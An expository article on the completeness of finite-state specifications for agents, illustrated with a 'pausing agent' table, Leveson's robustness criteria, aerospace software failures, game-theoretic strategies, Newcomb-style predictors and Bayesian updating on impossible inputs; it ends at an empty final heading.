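# Completeness of Transition and Policy Specifications in Finite-State Safety Models of Agents

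## What is a complete specification of a finite-state agent?

A finite-state model describes a system by a short list of conditions it can be in, a short list of things that can happen to it, and rules giving its response to each event in each condition. A turnstile, for example, is locked or unlocked, and a visitor can push it or insert a coin, so four rules describe everything it does. Engineers write such models for network protocols, railway equipment and aircraft. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) describes a state-machine language developed from the requirements for TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on commercial passenger aircraft.

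The same description fits agents, meaning systems that observe something, act, and observe again. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent running on a real computer has finite capacity and can carry only a finite summary of its past. The paper defines the agent's state as this entire summary, including its memory, parameters, update rules and weights. On this definition, any agent without access to random bits has a finite-state description, even DQN and MuZero, two well-known learning programs. Nobody could write out such a description, and the models people do write are far coarser, with each state standing for many configurations of the real system. Researchers now build these coarser models for agents based on language models too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models whose states record the progress of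 the task, the agent's memory and its past tool calls. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reconstructs finite-state machines from agents' logs, which contain only 6 to 42 kinds of step.

A specification of a finite-state agent is complete when it gives a response for every combination of state and observation. The running system will do something in every combination that occurs, even if nobody decided what it should do.

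### States, observations and rules

The usual formal version is the Mealy machine, in which the output depends on the current state and the latest input together. Applied to an agent, it consists of:

- a finite set *Q* of states, one of which is the initial state;
- a finite set *O* of observations;
- a finite set *A* of actions;
- an action rule *λ*: *Q* × *O* → *A*, also known as the policy;
- a transition rule *δ*: *Q* × *O* → *Q*.

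An agent in state *q* that observes *o* performs the action *λ*(*q*, *o*) and moves to state *δ*(*q*, *o*). A *pair* is a combination of a state and an observation, and there are |*Q*| × |*O*| pairs.

A specification is *complete*, or *total*, when it gives at least one action and next state for every pair, and *partial* when it leaves at least one pair without a rule. Similarly, a total function has a value for every argument, while a partial function may lack one for some arguments, as division does at zero.

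A machine can be completely specified without being deterministic, and vice versa. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2021) represents a machine as a list of entries, each giving a state, an input, an output and a next state. The machine is deterministic if every state-input pair has at most one entry, and completely specified if every pair has at least one. If it is both, every pair has exactly one entry, and the functions *λ* and *δ* can replace the list.

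An author may deliberately permit several responses to one pair. In Huang and Peleska's example, a train's speed monitor should trigger the service brakes when the train goes too fast. Triggering the emergency brakes instead is acceptable, though hard on the passengers, but releasing the brakes is not. Huang and Peleska rule out requirements that accept every possible output, saying that these would make no sense. A pair with no rule leaves the agent as unconstrained as such a requirement would.

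A *gap* is a pair, or a condition within a pair, for which nobody has decided the response. A specification with a catch-all rule ("otherwise, do nothing") can still have gaps, because the rule can supply a response that nobody has thought about.

### The pausing agent

The running example from here on is the *pausing agent*, which carries out a task and accepts interruptions. Its states are Idle (the initial state), Working and Paused. Its observations are start, stop, resume and fault, and its actions are work, halt (break off the task) and wait. Each cell of the table gives the action and then the next state.

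| State | start | stop | resume | fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | work, Working | wait, Paused | no rule | no rule |
| Working | work, Working | halt, Paused | work, Working | halt, Paused |
| Paused | no rule | wait, Paused | work, Working | no rule |

Eight of the 12 pairs have a rule. The gaps are Idle+resume, Idle+fault, Paused+start and Paused+fault. An author could easily leave these gaps by thinking only through a normal day, in which the operator starts, stops and resumes the agent, and any fault happens while it is working. Only the Working state has a rule for every input. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) calls such a state "complete", and calls a machine complete when all its states are.

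A *completion* is a total machine made by filling every undefined pair. For each gap, an engineer can pick any of three actions and any of three next states, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to fill it. The choices are independent, so four gaps give 9⁴ = 6,561 deterministic completions. In general, *g* gaps give (|*A*| × |*Q*|)^*g*. The eight existing rules greatly reduce the number of completions, since an empty table would have 9¹², or about 282 billion. But the remaining 6,561 differ in ways an operator would care about. In 2,187 of them, one in three, the paused agent reacts to a fault by working. Only 1,296 never fill a gap with *work*, because excluding that action leaves six ways to fill each gap, and 6⁴ = 1,296.

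These figures count tables, and some tables describe the same behaviour. Suppose Paused+start and Idle+resume both produce the output work and lead to Working, and a fault in Idle or Paused makes the agent wait and then go to either Idle or Paused. Idle and Paused then respond identically to every input, so the choice of next state after a fault doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. With two choices for each of the two states, four tables describe the same behaviour. An implementation may also have more states than its specification. *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (2021) accepts any complete machine as an implementation if its outputs agree with the partial machine's on every input sequence that the partial machine defines. Because extra states are allowed, there is no limit to the number of machines that qualify.

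People also write partial machines on purpose. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) concerns programs that work out an unknown machine by experiment, where an undefined entry marks what the program has not yet determined. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) uses a separate term, "preMealy machine", for a machine that may be incomplete. An undefined entry is harmless as long as everyone involved knows that it is undefined and still has to be filled in.

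A gap can cause trouble only if the agent can reach it. A pair is *reachable* if it occurs in some run from the initial state. All four gaps of the pausing agent are reachable within two observations. For example, an initial fault gives Idle+fault, and a stop followed by a fault gives Paused+fault. None of the eight rules leads back to Idle, so under those rules alone the two gaps in the Idle row can occur only at the first observation. A completion can change this, for instance by sending the agent to Idle after a fault in Paused.

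Which combinations of state and input can occur also depends on the agent's environment. Abel and colleagues define the "realizable histories" of an agent and an environment as the sequences of actions and observations that have a non-zero probability when the two interact. If the operator's console disables the resume button until the agent has paused, no realizable history contains Idle+resume, but a different console might allow it.

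### Actions without transitions, and transitions without actions

Either the policy or the transition rule can be incomplete while the other is complete. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019) defines the two kinds of completeness separately. A machine is output-complete if its output function *λ* is total, transition-complete if its transition function *δ* is total, and complete if it is both.

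Suppose the pausing agent's specification also includes the sentence "If a fault occurs while the agent is paused, it waits." This specifies the action for Paused+fault but not the next state. One programmer might keep the agent in Paused, while another moves it to Working. Both agents wait when the fault occurs, as the sentence requires, but the second begins work at the next start signal. A tester who looked only at the immediate response to the fault could not tell the two programs apart. The sentence "After a fault the agent is in Paused" has the opposite omission. It specifies the next state for Idle+fault but allows any of the three actions, including *work*.

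Many definitions exclude rules that give a value for only one of *δ* and *λ*. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, require *δ* to have a value at a pair exactly when *λ* has one. This is mathematically convenient, but anyone translating a requirements document that contains a half-written rule into such a machine must discard the rule or invent the missing half, and the finished machine will not show that the rule was incomplete.

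*Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) notes that a policy based on the agent's entire history leaves memory updates implicit, since updating just means adding the latest item to a list. This works for any observation. An agent with finitely many states has to compress its history, so someone has to write a transition rule that specifies what it keeps, and that rule can be incomplete.

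Robotics and planning research usually writes such agents as finite-state controllers, which come in two styles. In the first, used in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023), the action depends on the memory state and the observation, as in a Mealy machine. In the second, used in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026), the action depends on the memory state alone, and an observation affects behaviour only by changing the memory. Every memory state in the 2026 paper's controllers has an action, so the policy is total, but the memory update is explicitly a partial function. The paper justifies this by assuming that designers will specify responses only to observations that can occur under their model, and adds that many automatic solvers do not consider other observations either. Checking that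 every state of such a controller has an action therefore does not show whether any responses to observations are missing.

### Guards, silence and the three robustness conditions

Tables are practical when there are few possible observations. A temperature reading has too many possible values to give each its own column, so modelers attach conditions to transitions instead. A *guard* is a condition that must be true before the agent takes a given transition. *Coverage* means that in each state, for every possible input, at least one guard is true. *Disjointness* means that no two guards leading to different results are true at the same time.

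Suppose the pausing agent reads its battery level along with every observation, and the author splits the rule for Working+start so that the agent works above 20 percent and halts below 20 percent. At exactly 20 percent neither guard is true, so the rule has a gap even though the table has an entry for Working+start. If the author repairs it by writing "20 percent or more" and "20 percent or less", both guards are true at 20 percent and the agent has two conflicting instructions. Zowghi and Gervasi (2003), in *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution*, argue more generally that adding requirements to make a document more complete can make it contradict itself, and that deleting requirements to remove a contradiction can open a gap.

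In the mid-1980s Leveson and her colleagues began to draw up formal criteria for finding missing requirements in the specifications of control systems. Among the criteria are three conditions that a state-machine specification must meet if the software is to be robust:

1. Every state has a transition for every possible input.
2. In every state, the logical OR of the conditions on the outgoing transitions is a tautology, that is, a formula that is true whatever the values of its variables.
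3. Every state has a response for the case in which no input arrives within a given period.

For a plain table, conditions 1 and 2 are equivalent. The OR for Working is "start or stop or resume or fault", which is true for every observation in the set. The OR for Idle is "start or stop", which is false when a fault arrives. With guards, the two conditions can differ. In the battery example, Working+start has transitions, but "above 20 or below 20" is not a tautology because it is false at exactly 20. Software can test whether the OR is a tautology one state at a time.

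The condition on silence has its own logical basis. *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) gives the example of a requirement that applies when there is an input with a value greater than 5. This condition has two parts, that an input exists and that its value exceeds 5, and it is false if either part fails. In the paper's notation, where *E* is an event and *P* the property required of it, "not (there is an *E* with *P*)" is equivalent to "there is no *E*, or there is an *E* without *P*". An author looking for the remaining case will think of an input with a value of 5 or less, but software that handles only the two ranges of values has no response when no input arrives.

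The pausing agent has no rule for silence in any state, so all 6,561 completions fail the condition on silence, although they satisfy the conditions on inputs and guards. One way to fix this is to treat a timeout as a fifth observation. This adds a column to the table and requires three more decisions, such as whether an agent that has worked for an hour without hearing from anyone should carry on.

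Jaffe and Leveson object to timeout requirements of the form "if there is no input for 10 seconds, then produce the output", because such requirements don't specify when the ten seconds begin. Taken literally, the example requires a separate output for every ten-second interval without input, and a single minute without input contains an unlimited number of such overlapping intervals. A usable rule starts the interval at an event the program can observe, such as the arrival of the last message.

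### Internal and external completeness

A reader can look for all the omissions described so far using only the specification. Jaffe and Leveson call a specification *internally complete* when it is closed with respect to the questions and inferences that arise from information already in it. *External completeness* concerns whether the specification contains what the application needs, so a reader must know what the system is for to judge it. In their example, an autopilot may control both the throttle and the aircraft's control surfaces, or it may leave the throttle to the pilot. Both designs are sensible, so if a specification never mentions the throttle, a reader cannot tell from it whether the omission was a mistake.

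Internal completeness requires more than filling cells. Jaffe and Leveson write that a specification requiring an alert when an aircraft is flying too low is probably incomplete unless it also requires a message when the aircraft is back at a safe altitude. This omission leaves no empty cell. An analyst finds it by checking what the specification already contains against the general principle that a warning should have an end.

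The pausing agent has a similar defect. A fault during work sends it to Paused, and a resume sends it back to Working, whether or not anyone has dealt with the fault. The model has no observation for "fault cleared", and the state Paused does not record why the agent paused. Filling the four gaps would not fix this, because Working+fault and Paused+resume already have rules.

External completeness has no absolute measure. Zowghi and Gervasi trace the distinction to three demands that the software engineer Barry Boehm made of a requirements document: that it leave nothing "to be determined", refer to no undefined objects, and omit no information. An analyst can check the first two by reading the text, but checking for missing information requires another source, such as the people who commissioned the system or the description of an older one. *Improving Requirements Completeness* (2023) observes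 that these sources may also be incomplete. Leveson proposes aiming for a *sufficiently* complete specification, one that distinguishes acceptable implementations from unacceptable ones in the respects that matter. For a safety-critical system, a hazard analysis can identify those respects.

There is also some evidence that a neat but incomplete document makes omissions harder to notice. Leveson cites experiments in which people given an incomplete representation of a problem did worse than people given none. In one experiment, which used diagrams of possible faults, both experts and novices failed to consider what the experimenter had left out, although the experts could be expected to know about it.

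### How the choice of observations limits the check

A completeness check runs over the pairs that the specification's author determines by choosing *Q* and *O*. Jaffe and Leveson state that when the OR of all the conditions is a tautology, the specification deals with every condition *expressible* in terms of the inputs and outputs that appear in it. The tautology gives no information about any other condition.

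A designer can make the pausing agent complete by merging observations, without deciding what the agent does in any of its gaps. Suppose the designer concludes that the agent only needs to tell "go" signals from "stop" signals, and merges start with resume and stop with fault. The eight rules remain consistent because the merged observations already had the same results in Working.

| State | go (start or resume) | stop (stop or fault) |
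|---|---|---|
| Idle | work, Working | wait, Paused |
| Working | work, Working | halt, Paused |
| Paused | work, Working | wait, Paused |

All six pairs have rules, so the table will pass any completeness check. The designer has in effect selected one of the 6,561 completions, in which a resume sets an idle agent working and a start does the same to a paused one. That may be a reasonable choice, but it was a side effect of the vocabulary, and nothing in the new table would lead a reviewer to ask about it.

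Enlarging the observation set has the opposite effect. If the agent's owner can withdraw its permission to act, and the designer adds an observation for this, the table gains three pairs and the number of gaps rises from four to seven, although the agent is no worse than before. Jaffe and Leveson describe the same effect in ordinary projects. Before the engineers have chosen a processor, the requirements can hardly include responses to its hardware signals. Suppose they then choose one that sends an interrupt when its power supply drifts out of tolerance and guarantees at least 30 more milliseconds of processing. The specification should now include a response to that interrupt, so a document that was complete before the choice becomes partial.

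Leveson cautions that the three robustness conditions ensure only that the software can always take some transition out of every state. They do not guarantee a response to every input condition the environment can produce, because many of these depend on the application, and people who understand it have to identify them.

More sophisticated analyses can have the same limit. Kraske and colleagues calculate how far a robot's sensors may drift from the designer's model before performance drops below a chosen threshold. Their method considers the worst case among all sensor models within a given distance of the original, and assumes that any observation with probability zero in the original model keeps probability zero. In one example, a rover examines a patch of sand to decide whether it can cross, and its instruments report the grains as smooth or angular, large or small. The analysis covers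 a rover that mistakes angular sand for smooth more often than its designers expected. The calculated margin does not apply to a reading that fits none of the four descriptions, such as one from a lens covered in dust, because the model does not include such readings.

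## Why specify responses to situations that should never occur?

An author who leaves a pair without a rule often believes that the pair cannot occur, but engineers answer that such beliefs are often wrong. For example, an author may see little point in writing and reviewing a response to Idle+resume that might never run, since nobody would press resume before the pausing agent has started. Game theorists and decision theorists answer that even when the belief is right, a response that an agent never carries out can still affect what happens to it.

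### Assumptions that stop being true

The claim that a pair "cannot occur" is an assumption about the agent's surroundings, which can change. Jaffe and Leveson give the example of a program that receives its data through a 1,200-baud modem, so data cannot arrive faster than 1,200 baud. Even a broken modem is unlikely to violate this assumption, because on most hardware an interrupt line stuck in the "on" position stops the transfer. But if someone upgrades the modem to 9,600 baud, data can arrive eight times as fast, and the unchanged program may have no rule for data it cannot keep up with.

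Reuse can change many assumptions at once. Britain installed air traffic control software written for control centres in the United States. People discovered only after installation that the designers had not taken zero longitude into account, and the computer folded its map of Britain in two at the Greenwich meridian. The mainland United States lies entirely west of Greenwich, so software written for it can work without distinguishing east from west longitude. Software that ignores the difference will plot a point one degree east of Greenwich on top of a point one degree west, which would produce this kind of fold.

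Faults are a third source of "impossible" situations. Jaffe and Leveson describe a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which a computer sits between the pilot and the control surfaces. A mechanical malfunction subjected the aircraft to accelerations the computer wasn't programmed to handle, and the aircraft went out of control and crashed.

In another of Jaffe and Leveson's cases, a test pilot commanded the computer to raise the landing gear while the aircraft was standing on the runway. The computer did so, and the aircraft was damaged. A search for empty cells would not have found the problem, since the software evidently had a response to the command. Presumably the software's developers assumed that pilots would give the command only in flight, but did not write that assumption down. Jaffe and Leveson recommend writing such assumptions into the conditions. Once the rule reads "if the command arrives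 and the aircraft is airborne, raise the gear", the conditions no longer cover every case, and someone has to decide what happens on the ground. They point out that as few as two requirements can form a tautology, so a specification can pass the tautology test even when its conditions omit important assumptions.

The pausing agent's rule for Paused+resume, which ignores unresolved faults, has the same weakness. If the author adds the guard "no fault is outstanding", the rule visibly lacks a response for when a fault is outstanding.

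The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, failed because of an assumption of this kind. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to navigation software carried over from Ariane 4. The software converted seven large-format numbers into a smaller format that could overflow. Engineers had protected four of the conversions but left three unprotected, partly to save processor time, because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. One of the three depended on horizontal velocity, which built up much faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4, and it overflowed about 37 seconds after ignition.

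Also, a situation that should never occur may in fact occur rarely. Suppose a fault occurs during one pause in 10,000. An agent that pauses 20 times a day will encounter Paused+fault about once every 500 days, so its developer could test it for months without seeing the case. A thousand such agents will together encounter it about twice a day.

Jaffe and Leveson accept that documenting every assumption and checking it at run time often seems expensive. They write that absolute completeness may be unnecessary and uneconomical for some applications, but recommend run-time checks for real-time systems in which improper behaviour could have serious consequences. In their view, an engineer may leave something out, but should first identify what a complete specification would include.

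### How often missing cases cause trouble

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She counted an error as safety-related if it had potentially significant or catastrophic effects, and found 87 such errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. She traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error that produced it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the human error likely.

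Behavioural faults, in which the software performed a function incorrectly, were the largest group, making up 52 percent of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo. Operating faults were required operations missing from the software, often a check that incoming data was reasonable. Conditional faults were nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit. They were especially dangerous, since 73 percent of them were safety-related. In all three groups, the main human error was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type involved a missing requirement.

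These figures support the view that omissions in requirements lead to serious errors, but they do not show how many of the omitted cases the requirements' writers had considered and dismissed as impossible. Testing caught the errors, so the figures are not accident statistics.

Lutz recommended that specifications include requirements for "defensive design", such as checking inputs and stating how the system behaves under unexpected conditions. She also called for models that predict the range of *possible* values rather than *allowable* ones. The allowable range for an altimeter on a parked aircraft is close to the height of the airfield. Its possible range covers every value that the instrument, its wiring and its data format can deliver, including a large negative number. Lutz also put the criteria of Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues into plain English in the *Checklist for Safety Critical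 Systems*, whose first two questions concern out-of-range values and expected inputs that do not arrive.

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by Prokop, examines 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, collected by two NASA teams, in which software in use behaved unexpectedly. About 90 percent were in aerospace. Reviewers judged that additional code could have averted 22 of the incidents (40 percent), which Prokop attributes to unanticipated situations and missing requirements. One of these was the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, when the software mistook a signal for a landing and shut the engine down too early. In 85 percent of all 55 incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, so operators cannot count on a crash to alert them to a missing case.

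The reviewers also judged whether anyone could reasonably have known about each problem beforehand. They classed nine of the incidents (16 percent) as "unknown unknowns". Even if all nine were among the 22 with missing code, that leaves 13 where the reviewers thought a reasonable effort could have revealed the missing case.

Prokop describes these judgements as subjective, and they were made with hindsight. The count also depends on how one defines the categories. The reviewers classed Ariane 5 as a programming error with no missing code, but one could equally call it a missing response to a number that was too large. The collection also contains only failures, so it doesn't show how many programs had similar omissions but never failed because of them.

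Prokop also doubts that better requirements would have prevented many of the failures. In 2007, F-22 fighters on their first overseas deployment had a software failure at the international date line, 18 years after Jaffe and Leveson wrote about the Greenwich meridian. Prokop asks whether someone should have written a requirement that calculations consider crossing the date line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the error. She thinks requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many such errors. Specifying responses to impossible situations therefore has the same limit as a completeness check, because the date line would have appeared in a table of pairs only if someone had made it an observation.

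### Plans for positions that the player will never reach

In game theory, a *strategy* gives a player's move at every point where that player might have to move, including points that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Suppose Ann moves first, Ben second and Ann third, and each move either stops the game or continues it. The game ends after the third move if neither player has stopped it earlier. They receive the following payoffs.

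| How the game ends | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | 1 | 0 |
| Ben stops at the second move | 0 | 2 |
| Ann stops at the third move | 3 | 1 |
| Ann continues at the third move | 2 | 3 |

If the game reaches the third move, Ann does better by stopping, which gets her 3 instead of 2. Ben can work this out, so he expects 1 from continuing and stops to get 2. Ann can work that out too. She would get 0 by continuing at the first move, so she stops at once and takes 1.

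Ann's strategy is therefore "stop at the first move, and stop at the third". The second entry matters even though the first ensures that there is no third move. Suppose the second entry were "continue" instead. Ben would then continue, because he would expect 3 from continuing and only 2 from stopping, and Ann would get 2 by continuing at the first move instead of 1 by stopping. So whether Ann should stop at once depends on what she would do at the third move, and we can't judge the first entry without the second.

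Reinhard Selten's 1965 concept of *subgame perfection* requires strategies to be defined at every point where a new game could be said to begin. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if, from each of these points, the remaining parts of the strategies are best responses to one another. This rules out empty threats and promises. For example, Ann would like Ben to believe that she will continue at the third move, but once there she would gain by stopping.

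Ariel Rubinstein doubted that people should think of such a strategy as a plan. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), he pointed out that an ordinary plan needs no instructions for situations it excludes. Someone who plans to stay at home does not decide which museum to visit. Rubinstein proposed that the extra entries describe what the other players believe this player would do after failing to follow the plan. On this reading, Ann's plan is to stop, and the entry for the third move describes what Ben believes she would do there.

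If Ann continues at the first move, Ben has seen her depart from her supposed strategy. He may conclude that she continued by accident and will act sensibly next time, or that she is not the sort of player he thought she was. He can't determine which is right from the payoffs alone. A theorist who writes an entry in which Ann would stop at the third move is in effect assuming that Ben keeps his original opinion of her.

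Rubinstein's objection has less force for a programmed agent. A person who unexpectedly reaches the third move can think about it then, but if a machine follows a fixed table of rules, its code and hardware determine its response before the game begins. The table's entry for that position also informs others' beliefs, since an operator who has read it can predict what the machine will do after a malfunction.

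### Automata that notice their own mistakes

When game theorists model players as finite-state machines, they have to decide whether a machine's input includes its own moves. The standard setting is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

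Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) used machines whose next state depends on the current state and the opponent's move. In *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (1988), Ehud Kalai and William Stanford used machines whose next state depends on the moves of all players, including the machine's own. They measured a strategy's complexity by counting the different strategies it prescribes for the rest of the game after every possible history, and showed that this number equals the number of states in the smallest machine that carries out the strategy. These histories include ones where the player has departed from its own strategy, so a machine that ignores its own moves could not represent every strategy.

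The grim trigger strategy shows the difference. The player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. A machine for it has one state for cooperating and one for defecting. First suppose that both players use machines that read only the opponent's moves, and that a malfunction makes the first player defect in round one.

- In round two, the second machine has observed a defection and defects. The first machine has observed only cooperation, so it cooperates and gets 0.
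- In round three, the first machine has observed the second one's defection, and both defect from then on.

If the machines read both players' moves, the malfunction itself sends the first machine to its defecting state, so it defects in round two and gets 1 instead of 0. The two kinds of machine behave identically unless an error occurs. After an error, the machine that doesn't read its own moves follows a rule that earns it one point less, so a pair of such machines is not subgame perfect.

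The better machine needs a larger table because it reads both players' moves. A machine that reads only the opponent's move has two states and two observations, so its table has four state-observation pairs. The better machine has two states and four observations, so its table has eight. In four of those eight pairs, the machine has made a different move from the one its state prescribes. These four pairs would never occur if the machine worked perfectly, but they determine how it recovers from an error.

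The pausing agent is a machine of the simpler kind. When it receives a stop signal while working, it performs the action halt and moves to Paused. If the halt command fails and the tool keeps running, the agent moves to Paused anyway, and its table has no observation that could correct this. A designer could add the observation "the tool is still running". Paused should have a rule for this observation because it should never arrive there.

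### Responses that a predictor reads

In the game between Ann and Ben, an unused entry matters because Ben forms an expectation about it. Decision theorists have studied an extreme case in which someone can predict an agent's responses exactly. The original puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a large box, or both the large box and a small one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

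In the transparent version, which Gary Drescher discusses in *Good and Real* (2006), the agent can see whether the large box is full before choosing. This gives the agent two possible observations, so its policy needs two entries. The predictor's rule must also specify which entry it consults. The table compares two perfect predictors. One fills the large box if the agent would take only that box *on seeing it full*, and the other fills it if the agent would take only that box *on seeing it empty*.

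| Response to a full box | Response to an empty box | Payoff if the predictor consults the "full" entry | Payoff if the predictor consults the "empty" entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| take one | take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| take both | take one | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| take both | take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The second and fourth policies differ only in their response to a full box. Under the first predictor, an agent with the fourth policy never sees a full box, because the predictor knows that it would take both and leaves the large box empty. Its unused response to a full box therefore costs it $999,000 compared with the second policy. Under the second predictor, an unused response can instead benefit the agent. An agent with the third policy gets the highest payoff in the table because of its response to an empty box, which it never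 sees.

An agent that decides only after looking can easily go wrong here, because once it sees that the box is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Wei Dai proposed a different method in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong that introduced *updateless decision theory*. Dai treats the agent as a program and its observations as inputs. For each input it receives, the agent chooses the output with the best results across all the worlds in which the program's output makes a difference, without first using the observation to rule any worlds out. In a follow-up post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* (2010), Dai changed the method so that the agent chooses the entire table of inputs and outputs at once. Choosing entries one at a time can fail when they have to fit together, for example if two copies of a program receive different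 inputs and win a prize only if their outputs differ.

Treating observations as inputs also helps with a logical difficulty. If the first predictor is perfect, then "an agent that takes both boxes on seeing a full one sees a full one" describes something impossible, and it is unclear what could follow from it. But a program can be run on the input "full" without contradiction, whatever the real box contains. A predictor that works by simulation runs the program this way on its own computer, and if the simulation is accurate, nothing available to the program shows that there is no real box. Deciding whether an input "ever occurs" therefore requires counting every run of the program, including simulated ones. If the program has no entry for "full", the predictor's rule gives no result, and the agent's payoff is undefined even if the box it eventually faces is empty.

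William MacAskill objects to this way of choosing policies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which addresses a close relative of Dai's proposal. In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent painfully, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that the agent would take the right one. If it had predicted the opposite, it would have left the left box empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Someone who chooses a policy in advance will prefer "take the left box, even on seeing a bomb", because it saves $100 and the chance of meeting a bomb is 10⁻²⁴, unless they consider death worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill thinks it is plainly wrong for an agent who is looking at the bomb to take the left box.

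The dispute matters to anyone filling in "impossible" entries, who can choose either the response that would be best if the situation occurred or the one with the best effects on whether it occurs. For most equipment faults these are the same, since the planned response to a broken pump doesn't affect whether the pump breaks. They can differ when people or other programs react to the policy. A company's rule against paying ransoms may prevent any demand from being made, but if one does arrive, following the rule may mean sacrificing an employee. The rule can deter criminals who have merely heard about it, so this example doesn't require a perfect predictor.

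### When Bayes' rule divides by zero

An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can also face situations its specification doesn't cover, because the rule is undefined for evidence to which the agent assigned probability zero. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden part of the world. The observer needs an *interpretation map*, which assigns each machine state a probability distribution over hypotheses, and a model, which gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the beliefs assigned to that state are the ones Bayes' rule prescribes.

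When the hypotheses stay fixed over time, the condition for each hypothesis *h* and input *s* is:

prior(*h*) × P(*s* given *h*) = P(*s*) × posterior(*h*)

P(*s*) is the total probability of the input under the machine's current beliefs. If P(*s*) is positive, dividing both sides by it gives the usual form of Bayes' rule and exactly one posterior. Virgo and his co-authors call an input *subjectively impossible* if P(*s*) is zero. The term describes only the beliefs attributed to the machine, and the real environment may well produce such an input.

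One of their examples is a machine with three states, two inputs and two hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses are "the pump is healthy" and "the pump is faulty", and the inputs are the readings "ok" and "fault". In the model, a healthy pump always gives "ok", a faulty one always gives "fault", and the pump's condition never changes. The machine's starting state assigns probability 0.5 to each hypothesis. Its other two states represent certainty that the pump is healthy and certainty that it is faulty.

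Suppose the first reading is "ok". Its probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the posterior probability that the pump is healthy is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the machine must move to the state of certainty that the pump is healthy. If the next reading is "fault", its probability is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and Bayes' rule gives 0 ÷ 0 for both hypotheses. The condition above becomes 0 = 0 × posterior(*h*), which every posterior satisfies. The machine may therefore remain certain that the pump is healthy, become certain that it is faulty, or return to complete uncertainty, and may even choose among these at random. Virgo and colleagues compare this to the principle in logic that any proposition follows from a contradiction.

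Replacing the zeros with very small numbers doesn't settle the matter, because the result then depends on which numbers one picks. In the pump example, these are the probability the machine assigns to a fault before the "fault" reading arrives and the fraction of the time that the sensor gives the wrong reading.

| Prior doubt that the pump is healthy | Sensor error rate | Probability of a faulty pump after "fault" |
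|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |

In the first row, a faulty pump gives 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 and a healthy pump with a sensor error gives 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999, so the faulty pump accounts for 9 percent of the total. If both small numbers shrink towards zero in the same proportion, the answers stay close to 9, 50 and 91 percent. Other proportions can give any other answer. The designer has to decide whether the earlier belief or the sensor is less reliable, because a model that treats both as infallible contains no information about this.

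The same gap exists for agents that act on their beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the theory to partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of problems in which an agent must act without seeing the true state of the world. They define when an observer can interpret a machine as an optimal solution to such a problem. If an input is impossible according to the interpretation, their consistency condition does not constrain how the machine changes state in response. They consider this reasonable because an interpretation under which an input cannot occur should have no implications for what happens when it does. As a result, two controllers can both qualify as optimal solutions to the same problem even if one shuts the pump down on a "fault" reading that was assumed to be impossible and the other runs it at full speed.

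Biehl and Virgo suggest in a footnote that the belief could, for example, stay the same whenever the denominator is zero, which would make their standard solution a total machine. This is a convenient way to complete a mathematical definition, but it would be dangerous in the pump controller, because a controller that was certain the pump was healthy would remain certain after any number of "fault" readings.

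Virgo and colleagues list several alternatives to permitting any posterior. The theory could allow the posterior to be undefined after a subjectively impossible input, or require it to be undefined. It could add conditions that make the posterior meaningful even then. Or it could accept only models and interpretation maps under which no input is ever subjectively impossible. This last option resembles the common advice in statistics to reserve probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and truths. It guarantees that Bayes' rule always gives an answer for the inputs in the model, but the designer has to supply the small probabilities that replace the zeros, and these determine the answer.

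### Policies that cover only what they can reach

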